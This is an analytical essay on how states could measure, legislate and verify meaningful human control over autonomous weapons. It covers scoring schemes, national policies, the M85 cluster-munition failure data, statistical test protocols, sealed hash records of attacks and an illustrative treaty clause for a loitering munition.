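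### A moral question that nobody foresaw

A munition can stay within every limit on its use and still make an attack that nobody has weighed against the harm to civilians. Suppose an officer restricts it to one attack on a radar vehicle, within a small area and a two-hour period. During the flight a dam breaks, and the radar's crew uses the vehicle's roof to carry stranded villagers to higher ground. The munition stays within its settings, correctly identifies the radar and dives on it, but nobody has decided whether destroying the radar was worth the villagers' lives.

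Boulanin and colleagues hold that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control measures at the point of use that let people judge the specific attack. The ICRC adds that advance instructions alone are not sufficient precautions, because the duty to do everything feasible to call off an unlawful attack continues after launch.

Wood answers that circumstances can change even between firing a bullet and hitting the target, and that nobody concludes from this that riflemen lack control. This is true, but the length of the interval matters. Suppose an unforeseen change happens near a given target once every 100 hours on average. The chance of one is about 0.02 per cent during a shell's one-minute flight and about 2 per cent over two hours.

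An assessor could run exercises to estimate how much more often longer flights lead to strikes that the launching officer would no longer approve. After each simulated strike, the officer who launched the munition would see the scene as it was just before impact and say whether they would have called off the attack. Suppose officers would have called off 12 of 100 attacks with two-hour flights but only 3 of 100 with half-hour flights. Far fewer strikes would then go against the officers' judgement under the shorter limit. However, officers who have just seen villagers at the target may overstate how willing they would have been to stop. Exercises also include only the surprises their designers thought of, so the assessor should add recordings from real flights where they exist.

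## Deciding how much of each kind of control a use requires

Once an assessor has evidence about both kinds of control, someone has to decide how much of each is enough, which depends on the use. A gun that shoots down missiles over open sea raises few moral questions while it fires, but an officer working through a list of human targets faces a moral question about each person.

### How the two kinds of control come apart

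Suppose a ministry worries that nobody will be answerable for the strikes its software recommends, so it requires an officer to approve each one within ten seconds. An investigator then knows whom to question about a strike, but the officer has no time to weigh the decision. The requirement therefore makes someone liable for each strike while adding very little moral judgement.

If a committee weighs a strike carefully but votes in secret, its members are hard to prosecute if the strike turns out to be unlawful. A prosecutor has to prove what a particular member knew and intended, and every member can claim to have voted against the strike.

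The committee's problem is easy to fix, because its members can record their votes and a chair with the power to refuse can sign the order. A second signature would not help the officer who has ten seconds to decide, because it would only add another person with no time to think. Naming a responsible person is easier than giving that person time to judge, so if a rule accepts either, people will mostly comply by supplying a name.

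### Three ways to set the pass mark

Each use could get a score from 0 to 1 for each kind of control. The moral score could be the difference in refusal rates with and without added civilians in the planted-case test. The liability score could be the share of foreseeable failures for which the checklist names someone who knew the risk and could have acted on it.

States could combine these scores in two ways, or rely on a rule that does without them:

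- A *combined score* averages the two and sets one pass mark, here 0.5.
- *Separate minimums* require at least 0.4 for each kind of control.
- A *strict default* requires a person to choose every target, unless states have agreed on an exception for that kind of use.

The scores below are invented.

| Use | Moral judgement | Liability | Combined score | Separate minimums | Strict default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
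| C, ten seconds per name | 0.1 | 0.9 | Passes (0.5) | Fails | Fails |
| Committee with a secret vote | 0.9 | 0.1 | Passes (0.5) | Fails | Passes |
| A, after the captain has checked the surroundings | 0.6 | 0.8 | Passes (0.7) | Passes | Passes if states list it |
| B, one hour over an empty plain | 0.5 | 0.7 | Passes (0.6) | Passes | Fails unless states list it |
| B, six hours near a town | 0.2 | 0.8 | Passes (0.5) | Fails | Fails |
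| C, half an hour per name, with the evidence | 0.7 | 0.9 | Passes (0.8) | Passes | Fails |

All six uses pass on the combined score because a surplus of one kind of control makes up for a shortage of the other. The score should not be calculated this way, because the two kinds of control do different jobs and a signature cannot replace a decision about whether people should die.

Changing the weights only changes which inadequate use passes. If moral judgement counts for 70 per cent, the ten-second approval drops to 0.34 and fails, but the secret committee rises to 0.66 and passes. Multiplying the two scores and taking the square root is better, since both uses then score 0.3. However, a use that scores 0.25 for moral judgement and 1.0 for liability would still reach 0.5.

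Separate minimums can detect both failures, but only if the scores are accurate. With 50 files of each kind, the planted-case test had a margin of error of about 0.15 either way, so a force that scored 0.45 might have a true score of 0.3. An assessor could require the lower end of the range to meet the minimum, which would also give states a reason to allow larger tests.

A single minimum of 0.4 may also be too strict for the ship's gun and too lenient for a list of people. The moral minimum could instead be 0.2 for attacks on objects in empty places, 0.4 for attacks on objects near civilians and 0.7 for attacks on people. The liability minimum could be the same for all three, because someone must answer for any unlawful attack. States would have to define these categories tightly, or each would put its own weapons in the one with the lowest minimum.

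### Levels of control and "if-then" rules

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini build on Sharkey's five levels of control to propose a strict default, under which a person must choose the target (level 1 or 2) for every weapon. They would permit weaker control, such as approving the software's choice (level 3) or being able to veto it (level 4), only as exceptions that states have agreed on internationally.

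Each exception takes the form of an "if-then" rule. The "if" part describes three things:

- **What the mission is.** It may be attack or defence, against known targets or targets of opportunity, and against people or objects.
- **Where it takes place.** The main concern is whether civilians, friendly forces or the enemy's own autonomous systems may be present.
- **How the weapon works.** Loitering, learning and swarming all make its behaviour harder to predict.

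The "then" part gives the level of control required. A rule for the ship's gun might read: *if* the weapon only defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles, *and* the airspace around it is clear of civilian aircraft, *and* its software does not learn during use, *then* level 4 is enough.

Use A would qualify. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept level 4 for purely defensive systems and name the Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS as examples.

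**Most forms of use B would not meet this standard.** They consider level 5, with no intervention after activation, incompatible with meaningful human control unless the area and time are so narrow that every targeting decision can be reliably traced to a person. They also treat loitering as a reason to require level 1 or 2, so the munition would have to send back images and let the officer choose the target. If the enemy jammed the link, the officer could not use the munition at all. This is much stricter than Wood's view that limits set in advance can be enough, and it would put armed forces that expect jamming at a disadvantage.

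**Use C would need more human control than it has.** Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow level 3 in two situations. In one, people chose the target during planning, and the operator only confirms that nothing has changed. In the other, the attack takes place somewhere without civilians, such as a desert or the high seas. If software picked the names and the people named live in a city, neither situation applies, and the officer would have to choose the targets.

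But moving use C from level 3 to level 2 might change very little. An officer who picks eight of ten suggested names in one minute has chosen the targets, and so is at level 2. Amoroso and Tamburrini try to prevent this with separate duties on training and design, which require the software to present understandable information and give reasons for its suggestions. These duties do not guarantee that anyone uses the information. Another weakness is that the secret committee passes the strict default even though hardly anyone could be held liable.

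The best rule therefore probably combines the strict default, which would determine who has to choose the target, with separate minimums for checking that the arrangement works in practice. The default is also easier to apply, since an inspector can usually see from a weapon's design which levels it allows.

### When there is no time to intervene

Any such rule is hardest to apply when there is little time to respond. Defenders of autonomous weapons point out that a ship's crew cannot consider each missile separately when several arrive within seconds, and that requiring them to do so could sink the ship. The time available depends on how fast the incoming objects are, how far away the ship detects them and how many there are. The table assumes detection at five kilometres.

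| Attack | Speed | Time until impact | Time per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missile | 300 m/s | 17 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Eight missiles at once | 300 m/s | 17 seconds | 2 seconds |
| One slow drone | 50 m/s | 100 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Twenty slow drones at once | 50 m/s | 100 seconds | 5 seconds |

The argument is convincing for the eight missiles but much weaker for the single drone, although both uses are defensive. An exception for speed should therefore depend on how many seconds there are to decide, so that the same gun needs approval to fire at one drone but fires automatically at twenty. More time does not guarantee a good decision, since the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute.

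The usual reply to the speed argument is that the captain makes one moral decision for all these similar shots when switching the gun to automatic. This reply fails if the captain switches the gun to automatic in port and leaves it that way for a month. A rule could make the decision expire after a set time, or whenever the ship enters a new area or civilian traffic rises above a stated level. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that split-second defences may need their own rules, with special attention to design. For example, a display could colour each incoming object by how closely it resembles a known projectile, so that the crew notices anything unusual.

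If switching on the gun counts as the moral decision in use A, launching the munition might seem to be the moral decision in use B. The Dutch government has taken roughly this position, known as the "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini think it has some merit for targets whose existence and location commanders know in advance. They reject it for targets of opportunity, because conditions around a loitering munition can change after launch. The time pressure also has a different source. In use A, the enemy decides when the missiles arrive, whereas the officer in use B usually decides when to launch, and can often wait or choose a weapon with a video link.

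American doctrine now applies the speed argument more widely. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved unpublished targeting principles, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The document says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It describes a shift from people starting actions to AI starting them while people monitor. It also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

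This wider argument has some merit, because a mobile radar may switch off and move within minutes, and an aircrew may die if the radar survives. But much of the time pressure in targeting comes from decisions about staffing. Rabechault and Zamora, in *'A moral red line'?*, quote the security analyst Jean-Marc Rickli as saying that American forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in Iran. Giving each of those targets half an hour of one officer's attention would take 500 hours, or 63 officers working eight-hour shifts. An armed force that can attack 1,000 targets a day can probably provide that many officers. Spending only ten seconds per name in use C is therefore usually a choice, except when a particular target is about to disappear.

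### Judgement embedded at earlier stages

Control can also come from people who are not near the weapon when it fires. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* treats control as a series of judgements by three groups. Designers choose the training data, the type of software and what operators see on their screens. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon and limit its area, targets and time. Operators guide it, watch it and stop it.

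Operators may have the least control of the three, because they tire, trust the software too much or cannot keep up with it. The limits a commander sets can do more good than a last-minute intervention. This supports the reply about the ship's gun and gives an assessor more places to look for a moral decision.

Whoever sets the confidence threshold for the munition in use B is deciding how much danger to civilians is acceptable in exchange for destroying more radars, and a designer may do this without noticing. If the munition is set to attack at 90 per cent confidence that a vehicle is a radar, it will miss fewer radars but hit more civilian vehicles than if the threshold is 99 per cent.

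As in Miller's drone example, several partial judgements can look like a complete one, so an assessor should record which question each person answered. The use should get a high moral score only if someone compared the likely harm in that place with the value of the targets there. Dividing judgement among several people can also lower the liability score, for the same reason as in the secret committee case, unless a named person has a defined duty at each stage.

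### The American directive

The United States has the most detailed public policy of this kind. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that "appropriate" has no agreed definition. In 2016 American diplomats said the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the environment.

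The directive sorts weapons into three groups. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An *operator-supervised* weapon selects its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it. Other *autonomous* weapons need no further intervention after activation.

Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials as well as the normal reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists the under secretary for policy and the vice chair of the Joint Chiefs of Staff among those who must approve a weapon before formal development. The weapon needs further approval before the armed forces can field it. A 2023 Department of Defense announcement describes senior approval as an extra requirement for autonomous weapons not covered by certain exemptions.

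One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that protect crewed ships, vehicles and bases from sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target only objects. The ship's gun in use A fits this closely. The directive therefore works like an if-then rule, but meeting the conditions removes an extra review rather than setting a level of control. The 2023 revision added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, whereas the original exemption covered weapons that save a crew's lives.

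The munition in use B would need senior approval, but use C would not, because a person approves each target. The directive therefore adds the least control to the use with the hardest judgement. This gap matters in practice. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* reports that Pentagon investigators identified flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and excessive reliance on the Maven targeting software as problems in the American air war on Iran.

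The boundary around semi-autonomous weapons is also unclear. Just Security describes a swarm of drones launched against a particular formation of enemy tanks. The drones arrive 20 minutes after the tanks were last seen, and the formation has scattered. It is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for the individual tanks. At 40 kilometres an hour, each tank could have driven 13 kilometres, which would put it anywhere within about 560 square kilometres. By then the operator's original choice is a poor guide to what the drones will find, although they are formally still attacking a group that a person selected.

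Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises a provision that lets senior officials waive the review in cases of urgent military need. It also quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. This could mean that the Pentagon was cautious about building such weapons, or that the exemptions covered every weapon it wanted. The directive does not ban any weapon, as the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023).

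### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive.

Congress has mainly added reporting duties so far. Under the 2025 defence act, the Pentagon must report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

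A Senate committee's draft for 2027 goes further and would write the directive's review process and "appropriate levels" standard into law (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It would also require provisions for supervision and intervention, manual control if something fails, and records of how a system selected its targets. These requirements would make both scores easier to assess, but the draft sets no minimum for either. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and it was unclear in the summer whether the Senate's text would survive.

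The Pentagon has also sped up approvals of weapons against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September 2026 from Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon. Under the order, lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. This leaves less time to ask, for example, how often a new gun would mistake a light aircraft for a drone, but it does not directly lower the level of human control, because the rules on use stay the same.

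### Britain, China and France

Britain used to define autonomy so narrowly that few weapons could qualify. Its 2017 doctrine counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand a commander's higher-level intent, a definition that a House of Lords committee called out of step with those of other countries. Britain's 2018 promise that its weapons would always be under human control therefore ruled out little. Its 2022 policy on military AI is closer to the American one. It calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement can be real-time supervision or limits set beforehand.

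British practice has sometimes been stricter. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe the Brimstone, an air-launched missile that could search for targets inside a box drawn by its operator. That mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person select the target with a laser. Britain may have moved in the other direction more recently. 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a Russian news item from June 2026, says in one line that the Financial Times had learned Britain might allow AI to choose targets in war, but one line is too little to establish a change in policy.

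China has not published a comparable directive for its own forces. It told the experts in 2018 that "meaningful human control" and "human judgment" were too general and needed clarification. It describes unacceptable autonomous weapons as having five features: they are lethal, act without human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon that lacks any one of these could fall outside the description. The ship's gun could do so because it has an off switch, and the munition in use B could if it had an abort command, even one that seldom worked.

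China was one of nine states that abstained when a General Assembly committee called for negotiations in October 2026. tv3.lt's *Rusija ir Ukraina jau išbando, o JT ieško būdų apriboti* quotes the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, who calls China's position a carefully maintained ambiguity. Britain's standard is vague about how much control is enough. China's is more definite but describes weapons that hardly any armed force would want.

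France bans fully autonomous lethal weapons and allows partially autonomous ones under a commander's "appropriate control". A French admiral told Rabechault and Zamora that the level of control depends on the operational context and how critical the system is. None of these national policies contains a number that an outsider could use to compare two weapons.

### Who should set the balance

States that want to set their own standards argue, as the United States told the experts in 2018, that no single level of control suits every weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject a single level, but they conclude that states should agree on a list of rules for different situations. An international rule can also require different levels of control for a ship's gun and for a weapon given a list of people to attack, so the need for different levels does not by itself show that each state should set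 its own standards.

A better argument for national standards is that each state knows its own weapons, has test results it will not share, and can react faster when technology changes. A fixed list could be out of date by the time states adopted it, since the group in Geneva has two more years of work ahead, and tv3.lt reports that the United States had proposed five years for a non-binding document.

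The opposing argument is that standards gradually loosen when the state that benefits from a weapon also decides how much control it needs. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles and the April doctrine are evidence of this, though neither shows that American forces have used a weapon with too little control. Standards can also tighten, as with the Brimstone, but outsiders may not notice a change in either direction. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that public information does not always show how far people were involved in a particular attack.

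States can weaken international rules too, usually before adopting them. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement, directly relevant to use C, for people to review targets selected by AI. Because the CCW works by consensus, an international minimum may be lower than some states would set for themselves.

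On balance, the minimums and the list of exceptions should be international, because a state cannot credibly judge how far to relax a rule for its own weapons. States could still decide how to meet the minimums, for instance by hiring more officers or approving fewer targets, and could set stricter standards. A state that wanted a new exception would have to describe the use and give its reasons to the other states, as Amoroso and Tamburrini propose. Exceptions could also expire after five years unless states renewed them, so that an exception written for shooting down missiles would not later cover other targets the same gun could hit.

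## Writing the measures into an agreement and checking compliance

States have already agreed numerical limits for other weapons, some of them in a protocol to the CCW itself.

### Numbers that states have accepted

The CCW's *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) limits how long anti-personnel mines may stay dangerous if they are scattered by aircraft or artillery, or laid by hand outside fenced and marked areas. At least 90 per cent of activated mines must self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one activated mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

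Another limit is easier to check. Anti-personnel mines must produce at least as strong a signal on a metal detector as 8 grams of iron does, and an inspector can test this in seconds.

The protocol allowed states up to nine years to bring older mines up to the self-destruction standard. The United States, Russia and Israel, which opposed binding commitments on LAWS in November 2026, are all parties to it. The protocol gives nobody the right to inspect another state's mines. Parties consult each other about problems and send in annual reports, which can cover their steps to meet the technical requirements.

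The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) uses numbers to define which weapons it bans. A cluster munition releases smaller bombs, or submunitions, over an area. The ban does not apply to a munition that meets all five of these criteria:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
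- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

An inspector can check the first two by counting and weighing. The third permits submunitions that find their own targets, so some of the exempted weapons may also meet the definition of LAWS.

The criteria do not include a maximum failure rate, although some governments had wanted one. The record of the M85 submunition helps to explain why.

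### The M85 in tests and in Lebanon

The M85 is a 292-gram Israeli bomblet, and a typical artillery shell carries 49 of them. If a bomblet does not explode on impact, a burning fuse should detonate it a few seconds later. Armies that stocked the M85 said fewer than 1 per cent of bomblets failed to explode. Some sources gave a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 per cent, which left out unexploded bomblets (duds) that had not fully armed. In later Norwegian tests, about a fifth of such "non-hazardous" duds exploded in a cement mixer.

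*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compared the claims with test results and with what clearance teams found in southern Lebanon, where Israel had used the bomblet in 2006.

| Source of the figure | Bomblets that failed to explode |
|---|---|
| Usual claim by manufacturers and armies | Under 1% |
| British planning assumption, Iraq, 2003 | 0.74% |
| Test of British stock in Norway, 2005 | 2.3% |
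| Test of 9,408 Norwegian bomblets, 2006 | 1.11% |
| Three strike sites in Lebanon | 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% |

Østern's *M85 study revisited* reports that three shells released 147 bomblets at one site, and 17 of them lay unexploded. A failure rate of 1 per cent would have left one or two. The researchers excluded a fourth shell from the count because it had not opened properly.

The researchers learned of the sites from reports of unexploded bomblets, so their sample excluded strikes that left none. Their figure of around 10 per cent is therefore not an average for every M85 fired in Lebanon, but this selection is unlikely to explain most of such a large difference. The news agency Inter Press Service reported in 2007 that other field studies had found rates of 5 to 10 per cent.

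The Norwegian tests took place on open sand and gravel, where the impact fuse works well. Only 35 armed bomblets needed the backup, and it failed in nine of them. On soft ground or among trees, many more would have depended on it. Some bomblets were also damaged before they landed, and the backup cannot work in a bomblet that has not armed. Conditions in Lebanon were fairly good too, with hard ground, well-kept ammunition and professional gun crews, so the failure rate could be higher in other wars.

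### The effect on the cluster munition talks

*How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie, 2008) describes a group of states, mainly American allies, that wanted to keep some of their cluster munitions. Several argued that self-destruct features made a munition acceptable. Borrie recalls that the M85 study, presented at a conference in Vienna in December 2007, strongly impressed many delegates. By the end of the conference, the draft had room for only one more exemption.

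In Dublin the following May, the New Zealand ambassador Don MacKay led the talks on that exemption. He often asked Colin King, a bomb-disposal expert who had co-written the study, for a technical opinion. The talks produced the list of five criteria. A shell with 49 bomblets of 292 grams each fails the first two, no matter how reliably the bomblets explode.

The study was one of several influences, since the ICRC and campaigners were also pressing for a wide ban. Lithuania has since left the convention, saying that newer cluster munitions are safer. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), which accompanied a new release of the study, denies that any munition on the market or in development changes its main conclusions. The organisation clears unexploded bombs and campaigns for the ban, but its demand for field evidence is reasonable whether or not newer munitions are safer.

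### What the M85 means for error rates and decision times

The failure rate in Lebanon was about nine times the Norwegian test result. If the false match rate of the munition in use B rose by the same factor, from 2 to 18 per cent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack during a two-hour search of 20 square kilometres would rise from 3.9 to 30 per cent. Fuses and recognition software fail for different reasons, so the false match rate could change by a different factor. But it would be unwise to base a treaty on the assumption that a weapon's error rate in war will match its rate in tests.

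Averages can also mislead. The Norwegian figure of 1.11 per cent combined 0.92 per cent for shells fired with a weaker charge and 1.47 per cent for those fired with a stronger one. Britain's defence ministry combined its 2.3 per cent result with a much better one from factory acceptance tests and reported 1.9 per cent.

The same could happen with decision times in use C. Suppose officers spend four minutes on each of 100 names during a quiet week, then 20 seconds on each of 400 names during an offensive. The average is 64 seconds, which would satisfy a one-minute minimum even though officers spent only 20 seconds on four names in five. A rule on decision times should therefore apply to the busiest days separately. It should also use logs from real operations, because officers in trials know that someone is watching.

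People can also take less care with a weapon when they are told that its error rate is low. King and colleagues cite a Human Rights Watch finding that the promised low failure rate "lulled" British forces in Iraq into using the M85 less carefully. An officer who believes that a weapon's false match rate is 2 per cent might similarly accept a larger search area.

The solution in Dublin was to rely mainly on features that people can inspect. For LAWS, the closest equivalents are limits on area, duration and number of attacks. States still need error rates to choose those limits, but they should update the rates with evidence from the field.

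### National weapon reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to examine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) proposes using these reviews to check human control as well, alongside a new legal duty to ensure it. Reviewers would ask, for example:

- Which civilian objects or people could match the target profile?
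- Can a commander know enough about the places and times at which the weapon might strike?
- What does the weapon report back, and can the commander still deactivate it?
- Who is accountable for its technical performance?

The proposal does not set thresholds that the answers must meet. It treats the answers as linked, so a weapon with a broad target profile might need a smaller area and a shorter time limit.

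A review can also cover several pieces of equipment together. If a force connects a remotely controlled drone to software that selects its targets, the combined system would need a new review. Software updates could also require a new review. Reviewing equipment together might cover use C, where neither the list of names nor the aircraft is an autonomous weapon by itself.

The main weakness is that each state reviews its own weapons and can keep the result secret. The December draft by the GGE on LAWS only encourages states to exchange practices voluntarily and allows for national security and commercial secrecy. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, put on record in September 2026 that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

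### Shared test protocols

If each state designs its own tests, two munitions with the same reported error rate may perform very differently. A shared protocol would set the terrain, weather, decoys and number of trials, and let outsiders choose some of the test objects.

King and colleagues calculated how many bomblets a tester must drop to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below a given limit. The same calculation works for false matches if the trials are independent.

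| Claimed limit | No mistakes | One mistake | Two mistakes | Three mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 157 | 208 | 257 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 | 386 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 7,752 |

To support a claim that its error rate is less than 2 per cent, the munition in use B would have to meet 149 look-alikes without a mistake, or 386 with no more than three. Three mistakes in 150 trials would not support the claim, although the observed rate is exactly 2 per cent. Testers should also fix the number of trials in advance. If they can keep adding trials after each mistake, they get several chances to pass, which lowers the real confidence below 95 per cent.

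Testing a large sample does not make the test conditions realistic, as the tests of 9,408 Norwegian bomblets showed. King and colleagues concluded that a treaty based on a maximum failure rate would need detailed testing rules and unusually thorough monitoring, which few states would accept. Their objection is weaker if the failure rate is only one of several limits, because a small search area still reduces the harm when tests have underestimated the failure rate.

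### Sealed records of each attack

Clearance teams could count how many M85 submunitions had failed because the duds stayed on the ground. Wreckage from an autonomous weapon may show what the weapon hit, but not who approved the attack or what they knew.

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed a way to preserve that evidence. Gubrud and Altmann wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who favour a ban. Their proposed treaty would require a person to select each target and decide to attack it, with narrow exceptions for supervised defences against incoming projectiles.

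They think it virtually impossible to prove that a weapon's software has no autonomous mode, because turning one on might be as easy as changing a setting. Inspectors would instead check afterwards whether a person had ordered a particular attack. The system would work as follows:

1. The operator and the commander each have an identity code, possibly stored in a physical key without which the weapon cannot operate.
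2. The console records what the operator sees, the commands it receives and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The part just before and during the attack command becomes the engagement record, which the state keeps.
3. A "glass box", whose hardware and software are public, calculates a *hash* of the record. This is a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes even one bit of the record. The box stores the hash with the time of the command.
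4. A second glass box, on the weapon, records when it fires. It also receives the hash and time from the console, to show that the two were in contact. The command must have come before the shot.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit from time to time, check the boxes and copy the hashes. They do not see the engagement records.
6. If there is enough evidence that a weapon attacked autonomously, the organisation asks for the record and compares it with the hash. The state can then disclose selected details to an inquiry.

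A matching hash is strong evidence that nobody changed the record after the attack, and the times help show that a command preceded the shot. The hash does not prove that the record was accurate when the console made it. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that proving a particular person gave the command is difficult, and they describe their design as a sketch. The hash also cannot prove that the operator thought about the strike, though inspectors could see how long the file was open and what was on the screen.

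A state could also keep weapons without glass boxes. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann propose combining routine inspections with national intelligence, which they expect to reveal any prohibited programme large enough to be a serious strategic threat. This is more convincing for a fleet of large aircraft than for small drones that can be reprogrammed overnight.

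The system suits use C fairly well, because the officer works at a console and decides on each name. For the ship's gun in use A, the most useful record would be of the captain's decision to switch the gun to automatic.

The munition in use B is harder to cover because it selects its target hours after the last command, then destroys itself and any box on board. It could send a final hash by radio, but an enemy might jam the link. The state should therefore seal the settings and the officer's decision before launch.

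### How much states would have to reveal

Turkey told the experts in September 2026 that their report should not be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data (United Nations transcript). Other states that build weapons probably have similar concerns, because someone who knows how a munition recognises a radar can build a better decoy.

Inspectors could still check a good deal under this position. They can measure a false match rate by showing vehicles to the munition without reading its software, and sealed records require neither source code nor training data. But the position would prevent inspectors from examining the training data for bias. Gubrud and Altmann do not think inspecting the software could rule out a hidden autonomous mode anyway.

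An enemy who obtained the database of hashes could still see when a force was firing, and how often, because Gubrud and Altmann's system stores the time of each attack with the hash. They expected a stolen database to contain only "strings of gibberish". A state could hide the times of its attacks by handing over one hash per day that covers all its records, but inspectors would then lose the independent evidence of the exact time of each command.

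The engagement record is also sensitive, because it may show how good a sensor is. If one hash covers the whole record, an inquiry must see the whole record even if it only needs to check the time limit. The state could instead make a separate hash for each item and reveal only the items requested. Someone could still find a simple value such as "2 hours" by hashing every likely time limit until one matched. To prevent this, the state would add a long random number to each item before hashing it, and reveal that number only with the item.

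No technical method solves the problem of a state that refuses to cooperate. The December draft calls for effective internal investigations of incidents but gives outsiders no right to inspect. If states will not accept inspections, they could agree to deposit hashes of their records with a neutral body and voluntarily produce the records after an incident. A falsely accused state would have a good reason to produce them.

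### Standards from NATO, IEEE and other bodies

In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for military AI, including accountability, traceability, reliability and "governability", meaning the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The principles contain no scale or pass mark, so they are not strictly a measure. In 2023 a NATO review board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI.

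Standard 7001 from IEEE, the international engineering association, measures transparency, meaning how well people can find out what a system did and why. It defines levels from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users and accident investigators, so that two assessors can grade the same system. It does not measure whether people controlled the system, but it could help to assess the records that effective control depends on. In 2024 an IEEE research group also published a framework for human decisions over the life of a military AI system. The framework helps in deciding whom to question but does not give a score.

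In the same year, the standards bodies ISO and IEC published a specification on the controllability of AI systems. It sets no thresholds for weapons, but it covers topics such as the transfer of control between a system and a person. Testers could time parts of that transfer.

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, find that no binding standards govern how states design, validate or deploy military AI, and argue that most existing frameworks lack concrete metrics suited to how these systems work. They propose stricter oversight for any system that depends on machine learning, poses risks specific to machine learning, and helps to decide or advise on the use of force. This would probably cover the targeting software in use C. Their test identifies which systems need oversight but does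 not measure how much control people have over them.

### An illustrative clause and annex for use B

Welsh's *Regulating Lethal and Harmful Autonomy* offers two partial drafts of a new CCW protocol. The first requires a person in the loop between selecting a target and engaging it, which would rule out the munition in use B. The second accepts a person in a "wider loop" that includes defining the class of target.

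The illustrative sample below follows the second approach, and no state has proposed it. Its numbers continue the invented munition example and are not recommendations.

**Article X: Loitering munitions that select their own targets**

1. A party shall use these munitions only against military radars mounted on vehicles, and only within the limits in the annex.
2. Before each launch, a named officer with the power to refuse shall weigh the expected civilian harm against the value of the targets, and decide whether to launch.
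3. If the party learns during the flight that an attack would be unlawful, it shall do everything feasible to stop it.
4. The party shall make a record of each launch, deposit its hashes with the treaty organisation before the munition takes off, and keep the record for ten years.
5. If another party presents credible evidence of an unlawful attack, an inquiry panel may request any item in the record. A party that cannot produce an item matching its hash has breached this article, even if the attack was lawful.

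**Annex**

| Subject | What the state declares before deployment | What it records at each launch | What others can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target profile | A false match rate below 2%, with 95% confidence, in each type of terrain | Profile version and terrain | Inspectors repeat the test with vehicles they choose |
| Area and time | At most 40 km² and 4 hours, and at most 40 when the two are multiplied | Coordinates, launch time and time limit | The panel compares them with the place and time of the strike |
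| Civilian traffic | Its method for estimating look-alikes | The estimate, and a calculated risk of wrongful attack of at most 4% | The panel compares the estimate with satellite images |
| Number of attacks | One per munition | Serial number | The panel examines the wreckage |
| Self-destruction | The share of timers that worked in tests | Timer setting | Inspectors test a sample |
| Moral decision | Results of planted-case exercises with launch plans | What the officer saw, the reasons for and against, and the time spent | Observers run new exercises, but cannot observe the officer's thinking at launch |
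| Liability | Who approves profiles, receives error rates and can stop an attack | Names, and signed receipts for the test report | The panel questions the people named |

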